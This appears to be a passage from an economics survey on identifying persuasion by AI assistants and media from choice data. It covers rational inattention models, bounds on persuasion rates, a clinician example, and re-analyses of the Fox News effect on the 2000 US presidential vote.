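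The exact cancellation in the headphone example depends on having only two states, in which the headphones either suit the user or don't. Caplin and Dean prove that final beliefs stay the same if the belief after the advice is a weighted average of them. With two states, any belief between 0.269 and 0.731 meets this condition. When quality can take many values, a belief is a distribution over those values, and most advice produces one that isn't a weighted average of the final two. For example, a hint that only rules out the worst pairs could change what people go on to learn and how often they buy. The cancellation therefore may not hold for the continuous utility shocks in Liao's model.

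The cancellation depends less on the use of entropy. Caplin and Dean show that the invariance also holds for other costs, as long as the cost of research is the average fall in some fixed measure of uncertainty. The final beliefs would no longer be 0.269 and 0.731, but they still wouldn't depend on the starting belief. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) later made the invariance an axiom for classifying such costs. It can fail when research gets easier as people learn more. Matysková and Montes point out that someone with a more precise belief may already know where to look or whom to ask. Advice from an assistant often has this effect, since a user who hears that the ear pads wear out quickly knows what to search for next.

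### How a persuader responds to checking

The company's advice may also change when research gets easier. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5, a recommendation has to raise users' belief to 0.881 to keep them from checking, and the company's maximum share drops from 41 to 34 percent. As λ approaches zero, the maximum approaches 30 percent and the advice becomes honest. Matysková and Montes prove that a persuader never gains when information becomes easier for the receiver to get. They also find that, with two states and two actions, the receiver never loses from this change as long as the persuader can gain from persuasion. In the example, the user's average gain rises from 0.19 to 0.26.

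If two assistants both gave the most persuasive advice possible, one that also halved λ would sell less than one that left λ unchanged. An analyst who assumed a constant λ and compared outcomes would correctly find that the advice from the assistant that halved λ was less tilted. With market shares alone, the analyst couldn't distinguish less tilted advice from less skilful persuasion.

Users with more than two possible actions can be worse off when information becomes easier to acquire. Matysková and Montes consider a receiver who would take a drastic step if sure of the truth, and a sender who would prefer a moderate step in the same direction. The sender withholds enough information to keep the receiver moderate. As information becomes easier to acquire, an uncertain receiver is more tempted to investigate. To prevent this, the sender has to reveal less, whichever direction the truth points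 in, so the receiver ends up knowing less. Once information is easy enough to acquire, the sender gives up and reveals everything.

These results assume that people can do as much research as they like, but often the only check has a fixed cost and accuracy. Suppose that users can try the headphones in a shop at a cost of 0.05, and that the trial goes well for everyone the headphones suit and for half of the others. To make users buy without a trial, the company would have to make them 90 percent sure that the headphones suit them, and it could sell to only 33 users in 100. It does better by recommending the headphones to 82 users in 100. Each is then 37 percent sure, which is just enough to make the trial worthwhile, and 56 of them buy. A company that urges users to try a product may therefore be relying on a trial that often goes well even for people the product doesn't suit.

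Matysková and Montes use a fixed check of this kind to show that a persuader may want the receiver to investigate. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rüdiger, 2020) studies a certifier who combines an applicant's disclosures with its own tests. Because the certifier can't commit in advance to how much it will test, the applicant may disclose less. The certifier may even be better off with a test that is more expensive or less accurate. A persuader can also exploit outside information through timing. In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2021), the receiver has a deadline and news arrives from sources the persuader doesn't control, so the persuader has reason to keep uncertainty high at first and persuade near the deadline. An analyst who recorded only the early part of a long conversation with such an adviser would underestimate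 its influence.

The effort of reading advice can have the opposite effect on its honesty from the effort of checking it. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) compares strategies that reveal bad news in full and lump good news together. Among these strategies, the sender reveals more when paying attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, because the receiver would ignore uninformative messages. So more honest advice could mean either that users find it easier to check or that they find it harder to read.

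### When advice replaces checking

Even an assistant with no interest in the outcome can change how much research people do. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies rational inattention to people who receive a machine's prediction before deciding. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, the prediction improves accuracy but can also make some errors more common and lead people to put in more effort.

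The headphone example can reproduce all three effects. Suppose the headphones suit only 20 percent of users, and λ is 1. At that belief, nobody researches or buys them. An assistant then raises the belief to 40 percent for a third of users and lowers it to 10 percent for the rest. The encouraged third start researching, and 28 percent of them buy. Of every 1,000 users, 69 now buy a pair that suits them and 25 buy one that doesn't. Missed purchases and bad purchases together fall from 200 to 156, because fewer people miss out on headphones they would have liked. But bad purchases alone rise from zero to 25, so a company that tracked only returns would conclude that the assistant had made decisions worse.

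Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask when advice lowers the overall quality of decisions. They measure quality by the average payoff of the final choice, without subtracting the effort of research, since an outside observer usually can't see that effort. In their model, users know how reliable the advice is and update their beliefs correctly. They prove that advice never lowers quality when there are two states, however many options users have, but it can when there are three.

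Their example is a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the case is severe, 1 if it is low-risk, and −3 if the patient has a condition that rules it out. These cases make up 10, 30 and 60 percent of patients, and λ is 1. Without AI, the clinician investigates and, by Matějka and McKay's formula, treats 86 percent of severe cases, 44 percent of low-risk ones and just over 1 percent of patients whom treatment would harm. An AI system then identifies exactly which cases are severe and provides no other information. The clinician treats all the severe cases. The remaining patients are now twice as likely to be harmed by treatment as to benefit slightly, and investigating which are which is no longer worthwhile. The low-risk patients therefore go untreated, and the average quality of decisions falls by 17.6 percent.

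The clinician is still better off, because the effort saved is worth more than the payoff lost. Training people to trust AI less, or making the system's one verdict clearer, wouldn't address the error, because it comes from neither misplaced trust nor bad advice. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice of this kind exists, quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower quality, if it leads people to rely on the advice and stop checking.

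In market data, the treatment's share would fall from 23 to 10 percent. An analyst looking for persuasion might infer that the system had steered clinicians away from treatment, when it had only flagged the severe cases. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests, searches and verification as well as final choices. Such records would also have shown the effect of the hints about the headphones, which cut users' spending on research by 18 percent but changed neither what they bought nor how well it suited them.

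## Theory: what can be identified when beliefs and information costs are unknown

In the examples so far, the analyst knew the correct prior, the cost of information, or both. An analyst who studies real users knows neither, and an assistant may influence their choices by changing either one. Econometricians have studied how much an analyst can infer from people's choices under assumptions of different strengths, and several of their results appeared in the autumn of 2026. The simplest approach is to assume values for both unknowns.

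### Assuming the prior and the cost

Zhu (2026), in *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers*, takes the prior and λ as known and works from market shares. The paper builds on a standard method for estimating demand that Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published in 1995. In their model, each product has an unobserved appeal in each market, which the analyst works out from the shares, as Liao does with the utility shocks. To separate the effect of price from that of appeal, the analyst uses something that moves prices without changing what people want, such as the retailer's costs. Shoppers in the 1995 model know everything about the products, while Zhu's know only the price and some features and must spend effort to learn about the rest. This includes how well a product suits them personally, which Liao's 2024 model leaves out.

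Zhu applied the method to 20 canned-tuna products that the supermarket chain Dominick's sold over 234 weeks, and compared it with a logit model in which shoppers are fully informed. In both models, raising a product's price by 1 percent lowers its sales by about half a percent. In the logit model, of every 100 sales the product loses, 94 go to the outside option (no tuna, or tuna other than these 20 products) and 6 go to the other 19 products. In Zhu's model, for every 100 sales the product loses, the other 19 products lose 39 as well, so the outside option gains 139. One possible reason is that when a can gets more expensive, comparing the cans becomes less worthwhile, so some shoppers stop comparing them.

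Both models reproduce every week's shares, so the shares can't be used to choose between them. The difference comes from the assumption that shoppers are uncertain and from the values Zhu chose for λ and the spread of shoppers' beliefs. Because Zhu also fixes the spread of tastes, setting λ to 1 fixes the ratio of λ to that spread, which makes it more than a choice of units. The losses among other products persisted when Zhu tried other values and other samples, but the size of the price response changed. In the 107 weeks when all 30 products in a wider set had sales, the average response to a product's own price was about three times as large in both models.

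An analyst of AI advice would face the same difficulty. Advice that gets people to look into one brand might take sales from rivals or bring rivals new customers, and the estimated effect on rivals could depend on an assumption about learning. Fixing λ in advance would also rule out the possibility that the assistant lowers it.

### Correct beliefs and an unknown cost

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, keeps the assumption of correct priors but estimates λ from the data. The method needs two observed factors that vary from market to market. A payoff shifter, such as a price or a wage, changes what an option is worth by an amount that people know. A cost shifter changes how hard it is to learn about the option without changing what it is worth. People also differ in how well the option suits them. They know how this fit varies in the population, but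 learning about their own takes effort.

Suppose the headphones suit half of all users. They are worth 1 more than the alternative to those users and 1 less to the rest, and the shop varies the price. If information is free, the first group buys unless the surcharge exceeds 1, and the second buys only if the discount exceeds 1. Wang defines a switch point as the value of the payoff shifter at which a person changes their choice. Here, half of the switch points are at −1 and half at 1, so their variance is 1.

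If λ is 1 instead, nobody buys at a surcharge above 0.43, and everybody buys at a discount above 0.43. Users who are unsure whether the headphones suit them rely more on the price, which they do know, so the share who buy climbs from zero to 100 percent over a narrower range of prices. If we treat this curve as a cumulative distribution of switch points, its variance is only 0.07.

More generally, let the option's value relative to the alternative be α + δz + Ω, where z is the payoff shifter and Ω is the personal match, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let π(z) be the share who choose the option at z. Matějka and McKay's formula then implies that the switch point S satisfies

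α + δS + λ ln[ π(S) / (1 − π(S)) ] = −Ω + λε,

where ε is random noise with a logistic distribution, which stands for the mistakes of people who learn only part of the truth. The log odds on the left have the same distribution as ε. When we take the variance of both sides, the terms in λ² therefore cancel, leaving

δ²V + 2δλC = 1.

V is the variance of the switch points and C is their covariance with the log odds. The analyst can calculate both from the share curve at each value of the cost shifter, but δ and λ are still unknown. Wang solves this by assuming that some values of the cost shifter bring λ arbitrarily close to zero. As λ approaches zero, V approaches its maximum of 1/δ², which gives δ. The equation then gives λ at the other values of the cost shifter. In the example, δ is 1, V is 0.074 and C is 0.463, so λ = (1 − 0.074) / (2 × 0.463) = 1, the true value. Taking averages instead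 of variances gives α, and removing the logistic noise leaves the distribution of tastes.

The method gives wrong estimates if information is never nearly free. Suppose λ is 0.5 for the easiest product pages and 1 for the others. The largest variance the analyst sees is then 0.22. If the analyst treats this as the free-information value, they would conclude that a discount matters 2.1 times as much as it does, and would estimate the higher λ at 0.34 instead of 1.

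Wang applied the method to 137 postings from 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The payoff shifter is the pay, and the cost shifter is how clearly the posting describes the work. Some postings say exactly what to do and how much of it there is, while others only ask workers to complete a survey. The estimated λ was lowest for postings that specified both the task and the amount of work, at 0.003 standard deviations of tastes, and between 0.008 and 0.016 for the rest. At these information costs, the average probability that a worker takes a task is 2.62 percent. The model predicts that it would be 8.90 percent if the costs were halved and 12.87 percent if workers were fully informed. Fully informed workers would also respond less to pay, as the switch-point argument leads us to expect. Doubling the pay raises the probability of taking a task by 22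 percent at the estimated costs, but by less than 3 percent under full information.

If an assistant halved these costs, an analyst who credited the whole increase to persuasion would report a persuasion rate of 6 percent, although the assistant had persuaded nobody. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from full information runs from −4 to 15 percentage points, so even its direction is uncertain. More data would help, since the interval was 4 to 15 points in a larger simulated sample. Wang also had to assume how many workers viewed each posting. When Wang replaced the flexible distribution of tastes with a standard family, the Cardell distribution, the estimated λ was zero for all four kinds of description.

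The assistant itself can't serve as the cost shifter, because it may change users' beliefs as well as the effort of learning. A company could instead randomly vary the layout of the assistant's answers, as long as users understood the same recommendation from each layout.

In an earlier article, Liao (2024) uses changes in which options are available to test whether people are fully informed. If everyone is, adding an option can't raise the share of people who choose an existing one. When learning is costly, it can, because the new option may give people a reason to look more closely at all the options. According to Wang, Liao assumes that the researcher knows how people's private tastes are distributed.

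Joo (2023), in *Rational Inattention as an Empirical Framework for Discrete Choice and Consumer-Welfare Evaluation*, uses retail promotions that inform shoppers about a product without changing its value to them. Fully informed shoppers would ignore such a promotion, so a response to it is evidence that they weren't fully informed. Joo doesn't specify the shoppers' prior beliefs and shows only that their choices would be optimal under some prior. This makes the model easier to apply, but an analyst who wants to know whether an assistant changed people's beliefs needs to know the prior.

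*Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice* (Brown and Jeon, 2024) studies people choosing insurance. Brown and Jeon could observe what each person should expect to pay out of pocket under each plan, while the person had to work it out. How closely choices follow these amounts indicates how hard the amounts were to learn, given the forms that Brown and Jeon assume for tastes and for λ.

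### Beliefs that may be wrong

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask what an analyst can still learn when people's prior is unknown and possibly wrong. They use records of individual choices instead of market shares. Like Brown and Jeon, they assume the analyst observes something each person had to learn about. In the headphones example, this could be a head measurement that predicts whether a pair will fit. The analyst would need this measurement for people who didn't buy too, so data on returns would not be enough.

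Such records reveal λ whatever people believe. In Matějka and McKay's formula, the prior affects choices only through P⁰, which is the same whether or not the headphones turn out to suit the user. Comparing the two cases therefore removes it. If the headphones are worth v more than the alternative when they suit and v′ more when they don't, and P(v) and P(v′) are the chances of buying, then

λ = (v − v′) / ( ln[ P(v) / (1 − P(v)) ] − ln[ P(v′) / (1 − P(v′)) ] ).

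We can try this on the three situations that all produced a market share of 23.7 percent. The overoptimistic users bought 51 percent of the time when the headphones suited them and 12 percent when they didn't. The odds are about 1.03 and 0.14, and their ratio is 7.4. The values differ by 2, so λ = 2 / ln 7.4 = 1. Where the assistant had halved the cost of information, users bought 70 and 4 percent of the time in the same two cases. The ratio of the odds is then about 55, which gives a λ of 0.5. Because the two estimates of λ differ, the analyst can distinguish a lower cost of information from misplaced optimism.

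The analyst can also recover the optimistic users' prior from the same data. Their odds imply that P⁰, how often they expected to buy before doing any research, is 27.5 percent, though they actually bought 23.7 percent of the time. From P⁰, the analyst can infer that they believed the headphones suit 39.6 percent of people, when the true figure is 30 percent. One price is enough because the headphones have only two possible values. With more values, the analyst has to see how P⁰ changes with something people already know, such as the price, and has to make assumptions that restrict how that factor affects the product's worth.

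This method still can't distinguish an assistant's advice from what users learn on their own. Kristensen and Zhu model a person who learns alone, and a hint about whether the headphones suit a particular user looks the same in the data as something the user found out. In the situation where advice caused the entire increase, the chances of buying were 58 and 9 percent. The formula gives a λ of 0.76 and a mistaken prior of 37 percent, although λ was 1 and the users' prior was correct.

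So far, we have assumed that users who look the same in the data are the same. Now suppose that some users like the color of the headphones, and the analyst doesn't know this. A user who correctly puts the chance of a match at 30 percent and values the color at 0.19 will buy as often at the current price as an overoptimistic user, in both the 51 percent case and the 12 percent case. Changing the price would distinguish a town of users who like the color from a town of overoptimistic users. Everyone who likes the color would buy at a discount of 0.51, while the overoptimistic users would not all buy until the discount reached 0.58. But if users' opinions of the color vary, there is no longer a clear discount at which everyone buys. A user who buys only at a large discount could have a different belief or just dislike the color.

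Kristensen and Zhu allow for unobserved differences in what people already know about an option's value, what they have to learn about it, and the cost of learning. The analyst observes only average choices, which depend on both the prior and the distribution of these differences. Kristensen and Zhu see little hope of separating the prior from that distribution without very strong restrictions, though they don't prove it impossible. This is a serious problem for measuring persuasion, because persuasion works by changing beliefs.

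The analyst can still identify the relative value people place on the features they had to learn about. The effect of a cost shifter on λ is also identifiable if part of that effect is known beforehand. The value of features that people knew from the start is harder to identify, because this requires either some knowledge of the prior or an assurance that the prior is not too far from the truth. How far it can be depends on how strongly choices respond to those features, and the analyst has to justify the limit with evidence other than the choices, such as a survey of beliefs.

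Unlike Wang's, these results don't require information to be nearly free for anyone. But the analyst has to know which observed factors people already knew about, which they had to learn about, and which affected only the cost of learning. In a conversation with an assistant, a single sentence could change all three.

### Allowing any kind of information

An analyst can avoid modeling how people learn by asking only whether some information could have led them to choose as they did. That information could come from their own research, an assistant, or both. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) answer this question for an analyst who sees how often people take each action but not whether the action was right. In one of their examples, the analyst knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how that rate differs between defendants who would reoffend and those who would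 not.

Their conditions link three things: what the outcomes are worth, the prior, and the frequency of each action. For each action a, find the beliefs at which a is a best choice. If s_a is the frequency of a, and μ₀ is the prior, then every state ω must satisfy

Σ_a s_a · [lowest μ(ω) at which a is a best choice] ≤ μ₀(ω).

This holds because beliefs have to average out to the prior. If people often take an action that makes sense only when ω is fairly likely, the prior can't make ω too unlikely. A similar condition applies to payoffs. New information can change which of two actions looks better, but the expected difference in their payoffs, averaged over everything people might learn, must equal the difference under the prior. So for any action b and any action c that people sometimes take,

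Σ_a s_a · [highest expected u(b) − u(c) at which a is a best choice] ≥ expected u(b) − u(c) under μ₀.

When there are at most three states, some information could have produced the observed frequencies exactly when all of these inequalities hold.

For headphones that are worth 1 more or 1 less than the alternative, a user buys when the chance of a match is at least 50 percent. If a share s of users buy, both kinds of inequality reduce to

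s/2 ≤ μ₀ ≤ (1 + s)/2.

A share of 23.7 percent is therefore compatible with any prior from 12 to 62 percent. By the same inequality, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate of 60 percent only if at least 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If an analyst knew that the correct prior for the headphones was 30 percent and saw a share above 60 percent, they could conclude that users were misreading the advice or held a mistaken prior.

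Below that limit, the shares are weak evidence about steering. At a prior of 30 percent, a neutral assistant could produce any share from zero to 60 percent, depending on what it told people and what else they knew. If the actual share is 23.7 percent, steering could have lowered it by up to 36 points or raised it by up to 24.

Even finding the range of possible priors requires knowing what the headphones are worth to users. Suppose users buy when the chance of a match is at least c. If the analyst can choose both c and the prior, setting them equal will explain any share of users buying. Users with no information would then be indifferent between buying and not buying, so any share of them might buy. Doval and colleagues therefore start from a given set of payoffs, for which the analyst might have separate evidence, and find all the priors that fit.

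Gualdani and Sinha (2024), in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, describe payoffs and priors with a few unknown parameters and leave people's information unrestricted. They keep every combination of parameter values for which some information could have produced the observed choices. According to Wang, this gives the narrowest parameter ranges that the data and assumptions can justify, as well as bounds on what people would do in other circumstances. Because the ranges allow for any source of information, they remain valid when an assistant changes what people know, but they don't separate the assistant's contribution from people's own research.

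### Bounds on the persuasion rate

Jun and Lee's approach uses random differences in who has access to a message and assumes that the message never dissuades anyone. It doesn't require knowing payoffs or beliefs. In the first example, the brand's share was 35 percent with the assistant available and 20 percent without it, and 60 percent of buyers used the assistant. Based on these figures, the persuasion rate could be anywhere from 19 to 69 percent.

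Data that link each person's use of the assistant to their purchase narrow the range further. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares with and without the assistant available, u the fraction of people who use it where they can, and b the fraction who both use it and buy. If nobody can use the assistant where it is unavailable, and its availability doesn't affect people who don't use it, Jun and Lee's bounds are

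(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀) ≤ θ ≤ (b + 1 − u − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The lower bound assumes that the assistant would have persuaded none of the non-users, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have bought after using it. Suppose 45 percent of users and 20 percent of non-users bought the brand. Then b is 0.27, and the persuasion rate lies between 19 and 59 percent.

The same data identify a single value for people who use the assistant when they can. If n is the fraction of people in regions with the assistant who neither use it nor buy, the rate for this group is

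(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀ − n).

Here n is 0.32, and the rate is 0.15 / 0.48, or 31 percent. Linked data are therefore more informative about the total effect on actual users than any of the models of learning. A company could apply the same reasoning to steering if it randomly gave some users a neutral version of the assistant.

The assumption that advice never turns anyone away from a product is easier to defend for steering than for the total effect. Honest advice often turns people away, as when the assistant's recommendations lowered the commuters' average share from 50 to 30 percent. Tilted advice is less likely to make someone drop a product they would have bought after neutral advice, though some users may notice the tilt and react against it.

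Without payoffs, the analyst can't tell whether the people who changed their choice were better off. An assistant that makes research easier and one that talks people into a purchase can have the same persuasion rate, as two of the three situations with a share of 23.7 percent do. The analyst also can't predict the effect of a strategy that nobody has tried. Recommending the headphones more often might raise sales, or it might lower them once users stopped trusting the recommendations. Predicting which would happen requires a model of what users know and believe.

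| Approach | Data available | Assumptions needed | What is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Market shares, prices, product features, retailer's costs | Prior, λ and spread of individual tastes all known | Effect of price and features on demand |
| Wang | Market shares, a payoff shifter and a cost shifter | Correct prior; entropy cost; information nearly free somewhere | λ and the distribution of tastes |
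| Liao (2024) | Market shares under different sets of options | Known distribution of private tastes | Whether people were fully informed; restrictions on beliefs and payoffs |
| Joo | Individual purchases and promotions | Promotions inform but don't change a product's worth | Whether shoppers were fully informed; demand, but not the actual prior |
| Brown and Jeon | Individual insurance choices and expected costs | Specific forms for tastes and λ | Demand for insurance and λ |
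| Kristensen and Zhu, no unobserved differences | Individual choices and features people had to learn about | Entropy cost; known role for each observed factor; limits on how known features affect value | λ, values and the prior, even if the prior is wrong |
| Kristensen and Zhu, with unobserved differences | The same | The same, with unobserved differences independent of observed factors | Relative values of features people had to learn about, but not the prior |
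| Doval and colleagues | Frequency of each action | Known payoffs; Bayesian updating | A range of priors |
| Gualdani and Sinha | Observed choices | Payoffs and prior known up to a few parameters | Ranges for the parameters and for choices in other circumstances |
| Jun and Lee, shares only | Shares with and without the assistant | Availability decided by chance; advice never puts anyone off | A wide range for the persuasion rate |
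| Jun and Lee, linked data | Each person's access, use and choice | The same, and availability doesn't affect non-users | A narrower range for everyone; a single value for users |

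## Observed markets: the Fox News estimate

Liao has applied the full two-step method to one real persuader, the Fox News Channel during the 2000 US presidential election. The voting data come from an earlier study that measured the channel's effect without modeling how voters learn, so we can check Liao's results against that study's estimate.

### The towns that got Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative 24-hour cable channel, in October 1996, a month before that year's presidential election. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, and Fox News had to persuade these companies one at a time to carry it. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5 percent of its towns, while Adelphia Communications, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 percent. Neighboring towns could therefore differ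 in whether they had Fox News for reasons that had little to do with politics.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences to measure the channel's effect on votes. It compared how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns across 28 states. Fox News was on cable in 1,807 of those towns by 2000. Before adjustments, the Republican share rose 0.25 points less in the towns with Fox News, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But those towns were larger and more urban, and their cable systems averaged about 45 channels, compared with 25 elsewhere. After controlling for demographics and the cable system, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 points when comparing towns within the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points within the same county. An effect of this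 size would have moved about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

The result depends on how the data are adjusted. An earlier draft, which gave small towns the same weight as large ones and kept towns with doubtful data, found no effect. With the controls, however, a town's 1996 vote no longer predicts whether it had Fox News in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan also checked whether towns moved toward the Republicans before Fox News could have affected them. Towns that had the channel by 2000 had not done so before it existed, and towns that added it between 2000 and 2003 had not done so before adding it.

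To turn the change in votes into a persuasion rate, they needed to know how many people watched Fox News because their cable company carried it. Their formula is

f = [ (v_T − v_C) / (e_T − e_C) ] × t_T t_C / d,

where v is the Republican share of the two-party vote, e the fraction of people who watch Fox News, t the turnout and d the fraction of adults who vote Democratic. T stands for towns with Fox News on cable and C for towns without it. The last factor accounts for nonvoters: winning over a Democrat adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, whereas winning over a nonvoter only adds a vote.

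In surveys covering 568 towns, having Fox News on cable raised the fraction of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. The increase is about 9 to 13 points if a viewer is anyone who recalls watching in the past week. The persuasion rate is 11 to 28 percent with the first definition and 3 to 8 percent with the second. For comparison, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that canvassing and phone calls before elections got 4 to 26 percent of nonvoters to vote.

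They considered two explanations for why viewers changed their votes. The first is that viewers were unsure how biased the channel was, so they could reasonably have taken its praise of Bush as partly deserved. That effect should fade as the bias becomes obvious, but the Republican gain was no smaller in 2004. The second is that viewers never discounted the bias enough. Liao's model adds a third possibility, that voters could know the channel's slant, discount it correctly and still be swayed in every election, like the judge who knows how the prosecutor investigates.

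### The same towns as markets

In Liao's re-analysis, each town is a market, and adults can vote Republican, vote Democratic, or do neither. The unobserved state is how much each candidate's policies would benefit the town. A clean-fuel policy, for example, might benefit a coal-mining town and a forest region differently. Voters know how such benefits vary across the country but have to learn which candidate is better for their own town. Fox News sends each town one of two signals, that the Republican is better or that the Democrat is.

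Liao divided adults into three groups by education. The first two columns below give percentages of all adults in each group. These are estimates from regressions of town results on the education of the population, because nobody observed how each group voted. The last column gives the fitted model's predictions for towns with Fox News.

| Group and choice | Without Fox News | With Fox News | Model's prediction with Fox News |
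|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less: Republican | 20.0% | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| High school or less: Democrat | 18.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Some college: Republican | 50.8% | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| Some college: Democrat | 29.3% | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| College degree: Republican | 30.3% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| College degree: Democrat | 39.7% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

The Republican share is about 4 points higher with Fox News in both groups that attended college, and about 4 points lower among people with a high school education or less. These differences largely cancel, so in a town with the average education levels in DellaVigna and Kaplan's data, the Republican share of the two-party vote would rise by 0.4 points, which matches their lower estimate. But the fraction of adults voting Republican would fall by 0.3 points, and the two-party share would rise only because the fraction voting Democratic would fall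 more. Turnout would drop by 1 point, whereas DellaVigna and Kaplan found that it rose or stayed about the same.

The differences within groups also look too large for the number of people who watched. Having Fox News on cable added at most about 13 percent of residents to its audience. If that figure also held for people with some college, the channel would have had to convert about two thirds of its new viewers in that group who were not already voting Republican. Liao suggests that the channel's message also reached people who didn't watch, through workplaces and places of entertainment. Other differences between the towns could also explain the result.

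### A signal that hardly varies

For people who attended college, Liao assumes that Fox News always signals "Republican" when the Republican is better for the town. When the Democrat is better by an amount Δ, measured in units of λ, it still signals "Republican" with probability

θ^(Δ²).

If θ is 0, the channel always tells the truth about which candidate is better. If θ is 1, it signals "Republican" whichever candidate is better, and voters learn nothing from it. For values in between, it is more likely to signal that the Democrat is better when the Democrat's advantage is large. Liao estimates θ at 0.945. The channel would therefore signal "Republican" 94.5 percent of the time when the Democrat is better by 1, and 80 percent of the time when the Democrat is better by 2.

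Liao reverses the formula for people with a high school education or less. The channel always signals "Democrat" when the Democrat is better, and sometimes also when the Republican is better. Liao estimates θ at 0.962 for this group.

Both values of θ are so close to 1 that the signals hardly vary. Their entropy is 0.038 for the groups that attended college and 0.055 for the other group, so at most about one town in a hundred gets the rarer signal. Liao concludes that Fox News gave voters very little information but still changed the vote by a significant margin.

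This is possible in the model because a small change in belief can have a large effect on people who have little reason to investigate. In the headphone example, students researched until their belief reached 20 or 80 percent, so raising their initial belief by one point raised their chance of buying by 1.7 points. If the choice mattered less relative to the effort of researching it, they might stop at 40 or 60 percent, and the same one-point rise would raise their chance of buying by 5 points. The estimated effect of Fox News therefore depends heavily on whether the entropy formula describes how voters learn.

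The precision of the estimates of θ is also hard to judge. Liao proves that the method would find the true value with enough towns, but doesn't derive a margin of error. One obstacle is that the usual approximations become inaccurate when some choice probabilities are close to zero. We therefore can't tell whether 0.945 is distinguishable from 1, the value at which the channel's signals would give voters no information.

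Liao also uses the model to estimate how many voters choose the option they would choose if fully informed. Fox News brings no overall improvement for people with a high school education or less. Among people with some college, the fraction who choose correctly varies more from town to town with Fox News than without it, while among graduates it varies less, even though both groups get the same signals. These results also depend on θ and have no margins of error.

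### Problems with the re-analysis

Liao gave the least educated group its own formula after seeing that its vote had moved the other way. Taken literally, the formula means that a conservative channel tilted its message toward the Democrats when addressing these voters. The model still fits this group worst, predicting a fall of 1.5 points in the Republican share when the estimated fall is 3.9 points. Liao suggests that Fox News may have designed programs for different audiences, but elsewhere defends assuming a single strategy across towns because the channel is national. A single strategy can move groups in opposite directions, as in the headphone example, where one honest assistant raised the students' average share and lowered the commuters'. Liao doesn't report whether one strategy could fit all three groups.

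A simpler explanation is that the towns with Fox News were different to begin with. Liao adjusts only for education and compares votes in 2000 rather than the change since 1996. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that, with controls for demographics alone, towns where the Republican share in 1996 was 10 points higher were about 6 points more likely to have Fox News. This relationship disappeared only when they also controlled for the cable system and compared towns within the same district. Towns with Fox News were also more urban. If people with a high school education vote more Democratic in cities than in rural areas, Liao's method would attribute some of that difference to the channel.

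Liao argues that it doesn't matter how Fox News chose its towns, as long as it used the same strategy in all of them. But the method also requires voters' priors to be the same in towns with and without Fox News, and they would differ if the channel entered towns where voters already had more reason to vote Republican.

The regressions don't seem to separate the education groups cleanly. For towns without Fox News, the estimates imply that 80 percent of adults with some college voted for one of the two main parties, compared with 70 percent of graduates, even though turnout in US elections usually rises with education. Towns where many people have some college may have high turnout for other reasons.

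The method also assumes that each town gets an independent signal, which Liao concedes is hard to justify for a national channel. Liao argues that Fox News covered several topics, such as foreign policy and the economy, and that each town may have paid attention to a different one. If every town received the same signal, the thousands of towns in the data could amount to a single observation.

In the other towns, where cable didn't carry Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that 2.6 percent of residents still watched it for at least half an hour a week, possibly by satellite. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found a larger problem when they checked the towns against records from Nielsen, which measures television audiences. Nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classified as having no Fox News on cable in 2000 did have it, and a quarter had had it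 since 1998. With the corrected data, the original comparison gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points. The error is more serious for Liao, who used the same classification to estimate what voters believe without the persuader.

### Using the channel's number instead

Martin and Yurukoglu also developed a design that doesn't require towns without Fox News. People watch a channel more when its number in the cable lineup is low, such as 25, than when it is high, such as 65. The number often depended on which positions were free when the local company added the channel. It did not predict how counties had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News. Satellite had its own lineup, which was the same nationwide.

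A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu explained that channel position is only a tool for measuring the effect of viewing. The effect of Fox News as a whole comes from scaling that effect up to the total amount people watched.

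Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people prefer news that is close to their own views, and their views then move toward the slant of what they watch. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and because the channel became more conservative. The 2000 figure is similar to the corrected estimate from DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison. The later figures are harder to check because by then almost every cable company carried the channel.

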